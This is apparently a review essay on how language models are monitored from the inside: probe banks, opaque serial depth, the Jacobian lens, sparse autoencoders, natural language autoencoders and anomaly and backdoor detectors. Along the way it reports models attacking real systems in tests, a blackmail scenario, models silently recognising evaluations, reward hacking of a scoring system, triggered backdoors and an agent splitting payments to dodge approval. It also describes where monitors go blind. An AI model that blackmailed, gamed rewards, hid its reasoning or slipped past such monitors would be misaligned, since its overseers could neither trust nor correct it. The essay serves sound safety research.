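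The argument is also limited, because a search's bias is not evidence that it missed anything. Suppose someone gives xeno-representations a 50% chance of existing and thinks that current methods would overlook them 99% of the time. Finding none should lower that estimate only to about 49.7%. The bias explains why the estimate hardly falls, but is no reason to raise it. Pierucci and colleagues make a good case for keeping the question open, but they have not yet given evidence that such representations exist.

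This question may matter less to an operator than it seems, because so many ordinary concepts also lack probes. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, researchers had found about 3% of the concepts at most. Even if a person could understand all 30 million features, 50 probes would leave nearly all of them without a probe.

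Pierucci and colleagues propose searching for structures inside a model without deciding in advance what they mean. Researchers would look for activity that recurs across contexts, then alter it and test on separate data whether behaviour changes in specific, repeatable ways. Matched changes in random directions would help rule out general disruption. If researchers still could not explain a structure, they could give it an identifier and monitor it. But an operator would have to learn from its effects on behaviour whether high activity was a reason for alarm.

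### Opaque serial depth

How much a model can compute without leaving a readable record depends partly on its architecture. Many language models solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which a monitor can read. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses the term "opaque serial depth" for how long a computation can run between these readable steps.

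The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, treat a network as a circuit of simple operations. An operation either combines two numbers, by adding them for example, or applies a function to one number. Operations that can run at the same time do not add to each other's depth, so depth counts the longest chain in which each operation has to wait for the one before. For a network that computes a function f,

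Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (the length of the longest path through C)

where C ranges over the circuits that compute f and whose size is at most polynomial in the network's number of parameters. This restriction excludes enormous lookup tables. To get the opaque serial depth, the researchers mark some points in the computation as interpretable, usually the input and output tokens, and take the greatest depth between them.

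Finding the shallowest possible circuit is probably infeasible for a large network, but the circuit the network already implements gives an upper bound. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up, because a circuit can add many pairs at once. A neuron with four inputs therefore needs one step to multiply them by its weights, two to add the results and one to apply its activation function. A small network with one input, two layers of four neurons and one output has a depth of at most 9, with 2 steps for the first layer, 4 for the second and 3 for the output.

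The table gives the bounds that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the sequence.

| Model | Bound for T tokens | Bound at maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

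Doubling the sequence length adds only 20 steps to the bound for the largest model. If a task needs far more successive steps than the bound allows, the model can't complete it between two tokens, so some of the work has to pass through the text.

The researchers also wrote a program that calculates bounds automatically. Its results for Gemma 3 were about 28% higher than the hand calculations. It gave a bound of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The mixture-of-experts calculation assumed 512 tokens, whereas the Gemma calculation used the maximum length. But under the hand-derived formula, this difference in length accounts for only 128 steps, so most of the gap between the two bounds must have other causes.

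These figures limit how long a hidden chain of computation can be, but they do not measure how much reasoning a model does or limit how many computations run in parallel. Several thousand successive steps may well be enough for many relevant computations, and the invoice agent's plan is short. The bound therefore gives little reason to trust a probe bank unless the stated risk requires a long calculation.

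The bound also assumes that written tokens are interpretable, which some evidence complicates. Pierucci and colleagues describe Anthropic's investigation of incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems during misconfigured tests. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation, but making it clearer that the environment was real did not reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. Even accurate text may not reveal the algorithm, since an interpretable point in a circuit is only a snapshot of the computation, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note.

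Other designs would allow much longer chains of opaque computation. Some proposed models would pass vectors back into the network in place of written reasoning. If nobody can interpret those vectors, the opaque depth grows in proportion to the number of hidden reasoning steps. For a model like Gemma 3 27B, at about 11,662 per step, a thousand steps would raise the bound to nearly 12 million. A model that stored uninterpretable activations in a permanent memory could keep building on them across conversations, so neither its size nor the length of any one conversation would limit its opaque depth.

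### Processing outside the verbalizable part

Gurnee and colleagues studied what some of this internal activity contains. They built the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates an activation into words the model is disposed to say. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation would affect the final layer at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. This gives a matrix J for the layer. The lens reading for an activation h is

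lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the vector, W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a list of tokens ranked by probability. In effect, the lens is a set of linear probes, one for each token, and building it required no labelled examples.

Typically, no more than about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the activations that such a small set can combine to produce. The J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, but some kinds of reasoning depend heavily on it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the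 researchers replaced the internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

To check that the J-space was responsible, the researchers built representations of such unspoken steps without using the lens. They split each one into its J-space component, typically 10% to 15% of its variance, and the rest. Over 90 prompts, swapping the J-space component produced the predicted new answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space readings fixed. The share of variance outside the J-space is therefore a poor measure of how much important reasoning happens there.

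The lens can miss a character count that the model is using. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens readings. Swapping the numbers in the forties for the corresponding ones in the sixties changed the answer to 65. When the model only had to continue the passage at the same line width, it still used the count, but no numbers appeared in the readings and the same swap did not move the line break.

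A broader test had a similar result. The researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each token across a range of layers. In the most severe version, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Anthropic says in its summary that the J-space plays no part in most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts.

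This makes the lens promising for detecting harmful behaviour that needs flexible reasoning. In the blackmail test, it also revealed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model represented the situation as artificial. Removing a set of directions for such words raised blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs, so the lens had picked up something that affected the model's behaviour.

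Gurnee and colleagues caution that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour could bypass the J-space, as routine line-breaking does, so the lens might not detect it. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

It would also miss any xeno-representations that exist, because each of its directions corresponds to an existing word or part of a word. The researchers found that most sparse autoencoder features lie outside the J-space, but these look more ordinary and mostly concern low-level syntax and bookkeeping. This is mildly reassuring, but the description relies on people being able to interpret the features, and Pierucci and colleagues criticise that reliance.

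### Whether inspection could become reliable

Amodei hopes that interpretability will lead to something like a brain scan for models, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly that such a method would become reliable within 5 to 10 years, and Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. But he worried that AI systems might become extremely capable before then.

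His optimism rested partly on the discovery of features and circuits, and partly on an exercise in which one team deliberately introduced a flaw into a model and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is evidence that the tools can help an investigation, but those teams knew there was a flaw to find, while an operator whose probes detect nothing doesn't know whether there is one.

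By contrast, Neel Nanda said in 2025 that he had come to doubt that interpretability would provide highly reliable safeguards for systems far more capable than people, though he had once seen it as the route to them. Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the paper on deception detectors with Smith and Chughtai. By high reliability he meant something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He pointed to errors in even the best tools and to the difficulty of proving a negative. If researchers find no deception circuit, they can't easily say whether they have to understand 90% or 99.99% of the model before they can rule one out.

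Nanda did not expect testing a model's behaviour to be highly reliable either. He recommended combining imperfect methods, including interpretability, that make different mistakes. He was unsure of his forecast, partly because AI systems might make breakthroughs in interpretability research.

A method that reliably detected most problems would be a major achievement, but a bank of probes is sufficient only if it catches every relevant state. Anthropic could therefore meet its goal and Nanda could still be right. Later work partly supports both views. The Jacobian lens can reveal assessments that a model never writes down, and Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open model in a commentary to which Dehaene and colleagues also contributed. But the lens's developers warn of a gap involving practised behaviour, which is the kind of gap that worries Nanda.

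One reply to Nanda was that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest. He agreed that this might work under a strict enough definition of understanding. But current explanations can contain information that nobody has noticed, for example in exactly how strongly a feature activates. He was also unsure what might emerge from many simple rules that each make sense on their own. The invoice agent is a small example, since its rules about approvals and part payments are all easy to understand and cause a problem only when it uses them together.

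## Measuring how much of a model's activity is covered

Nanda asks whether researchers must understand 90% or 99.99% of a model, which presumes that they can measure the share. Several measures of coverage exist, but each is a percentage of something different, so 90% on one may mean much less than 90% on another.

### The in-span fraction

Lee and Kondor propose a measure for probe banks called the in-span fraction, or ISF. It takes a concept that already has a probe and asks how much of that probe's weight vector lies in the directions that the bank reads. If w is the weight vector and the rows of a matrix Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the bank's directions, then

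ISF(w) = ‖Qw‖² / ‖w‖²

where ‖·‖ means length. Suppose the bank consists of the probes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the new probe is (3, 0, 4). Its squared length is 25, of which 9 lies in the bank's directions, so the ISF is 0.36. A probe with an ISF of 0 lies entirely in the blind subspace, and one with an ISF of 1 would add nothing to what the bank can separate.

Lee and Kondor use the score to judge whether a monitor can be moved to another model without new labels. They trained 11 probes on the open model Qwen-7B for toxicity, sentiment, jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), two broad measures of harmful content and six specific kinds of harm. They ran the same unlabelled texts through Qwen-7B and Mistral-7B, which is from another model family, and fitted a regression linking the two models' activations along the bank's directions.

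On Mistral, the sentiment probe reached an AUROC of 0.972 and the toxicity probe 0.926, both close to their results on Qwen. The jailbreaking probe's AUROC fell from 0.974 on Qwen to 0.669 on Mistral. All three probes were in the bank and therefore had an ISF of about 1, so full coverage by this measure did not guarantee successful transfer.

The results also depended on which unlabelled texts were used. In a transfer to a smaller Qwen model, a regression fitted only on film reviews scored 0.966 for sentiment but 0.596 for toxicity. Film reviews presumably produce little activity along the toxicity directions, so the regression had little to learn from.

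To test the score, Lee and Kondor removed one probe at a time, calculated its ISF against the other ten, and transferred it through the remaining directions. The table gives the results for Mistral. Its last column shows a transfer that could use every direction in the layer.

| Removed probe | ISF after removal | AUROC, remaining bank's directions | AUROC, all directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.001 | 0.490 | 0.972 |
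| Moderation (harmful content) | 0.019 | 0.757 | 0.820 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.170 | 0.922 | 0.669 |
| Toxicity | 0.181 | 0.636 | 0.926 |

Transfer for sentiment fell to chance once no other probe read its direction, as the theory predicts. Transfer for jailbreaking was much better without its own probe in the bank than with it. Lee and Kondor again attribute this to correlated probes, such as the one for toxicity, which explains why transfer was still possible after the removal but not why it improved.

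ISF and AUROC on Mistral had a correlation of 0.80 across 18 concepts. But 11 of those concepts were in the bank and scored about 1 automatically, so much of the correlation may come from the gap between concepts inside and outside it. A second removal test, with 13 probes, scored each concept while it was outside the bank. The scores ranged from 0.003 to 0.288, and their correlation with AUROC on Mistral works out at about 0.1. This is weak evidence because it covers only 13 concepts in a narrow range, but it doesn't suggest that the score distinguishes small gaps from large ones.

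Lee and Kondor's rule is to withhold a transferred monitor if its ISF is below 0.05. This threshold is low, though a random direction would score well under 0.01 against 11 probes in a layer of several thousand dimensions. They tested the rule on 21 concepts. Five (24%) fell below the threshold even though their monitors, transferred through all directions, reached an AUROC of at least 0.75 on all three target models. With only five probes in the bank, the number rose to eight (38%).

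They call these cases silent failures because, without labels, nothing would have shown that the monitors could be trusted. The name is a little misleading, since labelled tests showed that the monitors worked. The rule can also pass a probe that doesn't work. In the test with 13 probes, the privacy-violation probe had an ISF of 0.206, four times the cutoff, but did no better than guessing on Mistral.

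ISF is a fraction of one probe's weight vector, whatever cutoff is used. To calculate it, someone has to name a concept, label examples and train a probe, which they could then add to the bank. ISF therefore cannot measure coverage of a computation that nobody has thought of.

### Dictionaries and residuals

A sparse autoencoder does not need a named concept. It is a network that researchers train without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For an activation h, it computes a long list of numbers f₁ to fₘ, nearly all of them zero, and produces the reconstruction

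ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b

where d₁ to dₘ are the learned directions, usually called features, and b is an offset. The dictionary has more features than the layer has dimensions. Training brings ĥ close to h while keeping most of the numbers at zero, for example by allowing only the 64 largest to differ from it.

The part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, h − ĥ, is the residual. Researchers usually summarise its size as the fraction of variance unexplained:

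FVU = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation, so the denominator is the variance, which measures how far activations typically lie from their mean. An FVU of 0.2 means the dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained. Each FVU value applies to one layer and one collection of text.

Researchers have called the unexplained part "dark matter". *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested whether a linear formula could predict this part from the original activation, using dictionaries for open models from Google and Meta. The paper's two main figures are easy to confuse because they are shares of different quantities.

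| Share a linear formula could predict | Share of what | Range across dictionaries |
|---|---|---|
| About half | The variance of the residual itself | 15% to 72% |
| Over 90% | The variation in the residual's size between tokens | 70% to 95% |

Both figures describe the residual, so neither is a share of the model's activity. If a dictionary has an FVU of 20% and a linear formula predicts half of the residual's variance, about 10% of the original variance remains unexplained by either. The second figure is even less useful to an operator, because predicting the size of a residual shows which tokens the dictionary will reconstruct badly but not what it misses there.

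The predictable half may contain features that a larger dictionary would learn. The other half seems harder to reduce. In the middle layers of two Gemma models, with a fixed number of active features, it stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew. The new dictionaries that Engels and colleagues trained on this half reconstructed it poorly, and their features were harder to interpret. Larger and smaller dictionaries also did poorly on mostly the same tokens. If these trends continue, a dictionary of this type will not reach full coverage just by growing.

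### One dominant direction

A dictionary can also score very well and still miss much of the activity that varies with the text. In many language models, a few token positions have extremely large activations that depend little on the input, known as massive activations. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that one direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten open models they studied.

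Suppose the dominant direction accounts for 999 of 1,000 units of total variance. A dictionary that reconstructs that direction perfectly but misses a third of the remaining variance leaves about 0.33 units unexplained, so it explains about 99.97% of the total. A dictionary that reconstructs only the dominant direction would still explain 99.9%.

In general, if the dominant direction holds a share p of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

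total FVU ≈ (1 − p) × FVU outside the dominant direction

This matched Delisle and Tan's measurements to within 0.2%. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The fraction missed outside that direction is about 890 times the fraction missed overall, which implies that the direction held roughly 99.9% of the variance. Their dictionaries for the other models missed at least 12% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

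The distortion is smaller in some dictionaries that other groups have released. In Gemma Scope 2, a collection for Google's Gemma models, the error outside the dominant direction was about 2.1 times the total error. Some developers also rescale activations before training, which reduces the distortion.

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the dictionary and add it back afterwards. On Qwen this reduced the error outside the direction by 33.9%, which would still leave about 22% of that variance unexplained. In the other models they tested, the reduction was at most 4.9%. An operator can therefore correct the misleading score easily, but much of the unexplained variance it hid remains.

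### Known and unknown concepts

A dictionary with gaps might still be useful because it can contain features that nobody thought to label, but it has little advantage for concepts that are already labelled. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on dictionary features with ordinary probes. They tested both with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifted inputs, and the dictionary classifiers did worse on average in all four settings.

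The same holds where researchers know exactly what a model should represent. A model that has learned chess from lists of moves needs to keep track of the board. The survey describes a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which linear probes scored 0.98 on a measure of how well they recovered properties of the board, while the best dictionaries scored 0.48.

In both comparisons, the probes learned from labels, which would not be available for an unknown concept. Dictionaries could therefore compare better with probes at discovering unknown concepts than at detecting known ones, but that would not show that they discover most of what the model represents.

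With synthetic data, researchers can test directly whether a dictionary finds the true directions, because they know those directions in advance. Korznikov and colleagues, whose work the survey also covers, generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known directions and trained dictionaries with 3,200 features on those activations. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match in the dictionary. Another design found 99.9% of the directions in the same setting. Researchers can't run this check on a real model because they don't know its true directions.

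The features a dictionary finds also depend partly on chance. When Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on the same model from different random starting points, between 44% and 68% of one dictionary's features had a close match in another. Their correction for the dominant direction made little difference to this overlap. An operator could train several dictionaries to find more features, but would still have to work out which features were relevant to the risk.

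### Descriptions in ordinary language

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, that describes an activation in sentences. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

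Without preparation, the verbaliser writes nonsense. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off partway through and summarise what a model would be "thinking about" at that point. They trained the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the pair explained about 30% to 40% of the variance.

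In the main stage of training, which uses no summaries, the verbaliser writes descriptions of an activation and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from them. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original, and the reconstructor learns from the same examples. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from straying too far from how it wrote before.

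The finished versions explained 60% to 80% of the variance at one layer, measured over mostly ordinary text after scaling every activation to the same length. Scaling stops a few very large activations from dominating the score, but a direction common to many tokens could still dominate it.

### Unspoken recognition of tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to find out whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, and a grading model checked each description for signs that Opus thought it was in a test. A single description with such signs was enough to flag the transcript.

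This flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and the model never voiced a suspicion on 7 of those 10. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, gives rates of 26% on a popular coding benchmark and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1% on real conversations.

Nobody can check these results against what the model believed, so the team changed conditions that should affect whether it believes it is being tested. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, and the rate of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same in each. Adding an internal direction associated with being tested raised the rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something related to test recognition, but not that the percentages are accurate,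 because the rate also depends on how many tokens the team samples from each transcript.

In a test where Opus could blackmail an engineer, it voiced suspicion in more transcripts than the descriptions flagged. This gap in coverage arose partly because 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage. But even descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion did not mention it.

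### What reconstruction does not prove about the text

Training rewards the verbaliser for a close reconstruction, whether or not its description is true or even readable. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalisers began producing garbled text even as reconstruction improved, because the two copies had learned a code that readers could not understand.

The finished versions show little sign of such a code. When the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, reconstruction became only slightly worse. These changes would probably have broken a private code based on exact wording.

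False statements are a more serious problem. Some descriptions quoted sentences that were not in the prompt, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training while reconstruction improved. A false claim can still help the reconstructor. For example, if a text is about a Korean dynasty, a description that names the wrong king still indicates roughly the right kind of activation. Deleting a single true claim harmed reconstruction more on average than deleting a single false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

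A reader can check claims about the prompt against the prompt itself, but has no comparable record for checking claims about the model's reasoning. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it might infer something plausible that the activation does not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and try to confirm them by other methods.

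Descriptions can also leave things out. The researchers mention that a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to describe it, even when other tools can detect it. The verbaliser also writes hundreds of tokens for each activation, so the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Despite these limits, the method has helped researchers find things they were not looking for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions kept mentioning a Russian-speaking user long before the answer began. Those descriptions led the team to training examples in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original language.

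The team also compared the method with a sparse autoencoder in an audit of a deliberately flawed version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model had dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, which all came from exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers during training. An automated auditor had to find this common cause without access to the model's training data. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with natural language autoencoders and in less than 3% with other tools. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits but none for the idea that connected them.

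In an earlier study that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite, a sparse autoencoder helped auditors find the cause, but only when its training text included documents about the scoring errors. A dictionary can apparently reveal a concept nobody has labelled, provided the concept is common enough in its training text. Natural language autoencoders have a different weakness, in that their output depends on the layer they are trained on. The output of one trained on a layer just before the middle of the flawed model mentioned the common cause, while the output of another, trained two-thirds of the way through, mentioned only the habits.

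### Variance and effect on behaviour

The scores for dictionaries and natural language autoencoders both weight activity by its variance, which may not match its importance. Suppose an activation has two numbers, with variances of 999 and 1, and later layers use only the second to determine whether to approve a payment. A tool that reads only the first number would explain 99.9% of the variance but give no information about the decision.

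Parts of real models come close to this. The survey by Shi and colleagues mentions a comparison by Braun and colleagues in which one dictionary used 593 features for a direction that has almost no effect on the model after the first token, while another used only 2. Conversely, Claude's J-space accounts for little of the variance but has a large effect on some reasoning.

Lee and Kondor found the same mismatch in synthetic data. When they added 56 dimensions of irrelevant activity to both models, the accuracy of transfer through the directions with the most variance fell from 0.996 to 0.573, while the accuracy of transfer through the directions that the probes read stayed at 0.991.

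An obvious remedy is to weight activity by its effect on behaviour. Researchers can replace an activation with its reconstruction, let the model continue, and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting the next token. The usual score is

loss recovered = 1 − (L_rec − L) / (L_abl − L)

where L is the model's normal prediction error, L_rec the error with the reconstruction, and L_abl the error after deleting the activation. This deals with the payment example, because a tool that ignored the second number would score badly if the model had to predict approvals.

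The denominator depends on how researchers remove the activation. Suppose the normal error is 2.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 2.2. If setting the activation to zero raises the error to 10.0, the score is 97.5%. If replacing the activation with its mean raises the error to only 4.0, the same dictionary scores 90%. Studies use both methods, and Shi and colleagues warn that the resulting scores are not comparable.

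Weighting by effect does not always give a different result from measuring by size. Engels and colleagues found that the predictable and unpredictable parts of the residual each increased prediction error roughly in proportion to their size, so size was a reasonable guide to effect on ordinary text. The residual therefore contains information the model uses, and an operator cannot dismiss it as noise.

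A feature's measured effect can also be an artefact of the dictionary. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much prediction error rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in a second dictionary for the same model, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. The dictionary had rebuilt the dominant direction from dozens of features whose components in other directions cancelled out. Removing one feature upset this cancellation, which accounted for at least 88% of the rise in error in the four models they checked. Training dictionaries without the dominant direction largely solved the problem, and 73% to 99.5% of the top features then recurred.

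A harder problem is that sufficiency depends on every relevant state, but loss recovered is an average over ordinary text, which can hide a rare state almost completely. Say a dictionary omits a computation that matters on one prompt in 100,000, and the omission raises the prediction error on that prompt by 5. The average error rises by 0.00005. In the example above, that would lower the score by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, even if the computation were the only dangerous one in the model.

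An operator could instead measure the effect on the dangerous behaviour, using prompts that bring it out. For a known risk, this is a much better test than variance or average prediction error. But someone has to name the behaviour and find the prompts first. With the invoice agent, a test set of bills under £10,000 would not have prompted the agent to split a payment, so whatever part of its computation produced the splitting would have had no measured effect.

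## Flagging unfamiliar activity without naming it

Anomaly detectors let an operator monitor a model without naming dangerous behaviours, such as deception, in advance. They flag activity that differs from a reference set of cases that people have checked and accepted. They need no examples of harm, and they do not identify what the flagged activity is.

In the earlier three-dimensional example, two probes gave the same scores to the activations (0.2, 0.1, 0) and (0.2, 0.1, 5). If the third number stays near zero throughout the reference set, a detector that uses all three numbers will flag the second activation, even though nobody knows what the third direction means.

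### Distance from the usual range

A common measure of unfamiliarity is the Mahalanobis distance, which expresses how far an activation lies from the reference average in units of the usual variation:

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the reference activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. If the numbers vary independently, the calculation divides each number's difference from its mean by its standard deviation (the square root of its variance), squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root.

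Two independent numbers with variances of 1 and 0.01 have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Measured in standard deviations, a shift of 0.5 from the mean is a distance of 0.5 along the first axis and 5 along the second. If the reference activations follow a bell curve, 99% of them lie within a distance of about 3.03 from the mean. A threshold at that distance has a 1% false alarm rate and flags the shift along the second axis but not the one along the first.

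The distance also picks up unusual combinations. If two numbers each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, they usually rise and fall together. The activation (1, 1) is then 1.03 units from the mean, but (1, −1) is 4.47 units away. Neither number in (1, −1) is unusual by itself, so a separate alarm on each would probably miss this activation.

However, a new mechanism passes if its activations stay in the usual range. With the variances of 1 and 0.01, an activation shifted from the mean by (0.5, 0.05) has a distance of about 0.71, so it is closer to the mean than 78% of the reference activations, whatever computation produced it. The invoice agent could pass too, because each £7,500 payment may produce much the same activations as any other payment of that size.

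Small shifts are also harder to detect in a large layer. With 4,096 dimensions and bell-curve activations, the squared distance of an ordinary case averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. A shift of 5 units in one direction adds only 25. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would catch a shift of nearly 15 units only about half the time. Researchers can avoid this by measuring distance over fewer dimensions, but the detector then misses anything that shows up only in the dimensions they left out.

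### Quirky models

Mechanistic anomaly detection, which AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described in 2022, aims to flag outputs that a model produced by an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that answers "airplane". The classifier may have responded to an airplane's features, or to a checkerboard pattern that someone trained it to associate with that answer.

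In an early test, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, 2023) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 tasks. This produced 96 "quirky" models that answered correctly when the prompt named Alice and made systematic errors when it named Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so the model accepts 12 + 14 = 36. In another, Bob's rule is that a review is positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words.

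The reference set contained only Alice's easy questions, because in practice people may be able to check only easy answers. The detector had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions, both of which differed from the reference set. The researchers trained a truth probe at every layer and calculated the Mahalanobis distance using the probes' outputs rather than the activations themselves.

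The AUROC averaged 0.94 over 11 tasks and was close to 1 on most. With one standard type of probe, it fell to 0.85 for capital cities, 0.83 for science questions and 0.78 for book authors, where the models' behaviour differed less between Alice and Bob. This detector could flag an unusual pattern of scores even if no single probe would have been set off. But it was blind to the same directions as the probes, because it used only their outputs.

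Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, noticed that every normal prompt in the design contained the name Alice and every anomalous prompt contained Bob, so a detector could succeed by reacting to the name. They replaced each name with a group of 16, put four of the Alice-like names in the reference set and tested on names outside it. On Mistral 7B, a Mahalanobis detector that used activations improved on only one task after this change, and often did much worse. The 2023 detector used probe outputs instead, so this comparison does not show how much its results depended on the name.

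The 2025 study tested many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. These included Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its neighbours are. The study applied them to activations, sparse autoencoder features and estimates of how strongly each part of the network affected the answer. The table gives AUROCs for four tasks on which both models had learned Bob's errors.

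| Task | Mistral, average of detectors | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average of detectors | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City population | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Review sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Detection worked well on arithmetic but was often close to chance on other tasks. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. The results for the best detectors also overstate what an operator could expect, because identifying the best detector and layer requires labelled anomalies.

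Using several detectors would probably not have helped much, since most did well and badly in the same settings. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis and local outlier factor detectors had a correlation of 0.97 when both read activations. Detectors that used effects on the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and some did slightly better than chance where activation detectors failed. But a simple combination of the two types did not improve results.

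The detectors did not rely on wrong answers. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.828 when Alice and Bob would give the same answer and 0.790 when they would not. This is encouraging because an operator can check an answer but not the process behind it. However, the detector may have responded to the type of character in the prompt rather than the faulty rule, since the two always occurred together.

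### Testing for shared mechanisms

Keenan and colleagues compare mechanisms using influence functions rather than distances between activations. Influence functions estimate how strongly a model's behaviour on one example is tied to its behaviour on another through shared weights. Researchers developed them to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, but here the comparison is with a reference set.

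The method randomly changes the model's weights many times, keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, it measures the model's prediction error on every reference example and on the new case, treating the model's original answer as correct. If the same mechanism produced two answers, a change that damages one should usually damage the other. The numbers in this simplified example are increases in prediction error.

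| Change to weights | Reference example | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Fourth | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |

Case A has a correlation of 1 with the reference example, and case B has a correlation of −0.8. The basic score for a new case is its average correlation with all the reference examples:

score(x) = average over reference examples z of corr(error on z, error on x)

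A low score suggests that the model answered by a mechanism the reference examples do not use.

The researchers tested this on backdoors, which are behaviours that a model has been trained to show only after a trigger. One set of models gave a fixed hostile reply when the prompt contained a particular tag. Another model gave the reply when a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing these replies from normal ones.

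| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Influence method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, tag, early in training | 0.779 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B, tag, after further training | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, tag, after further training | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2B, user's occupation | 0.554 | 0.982 |

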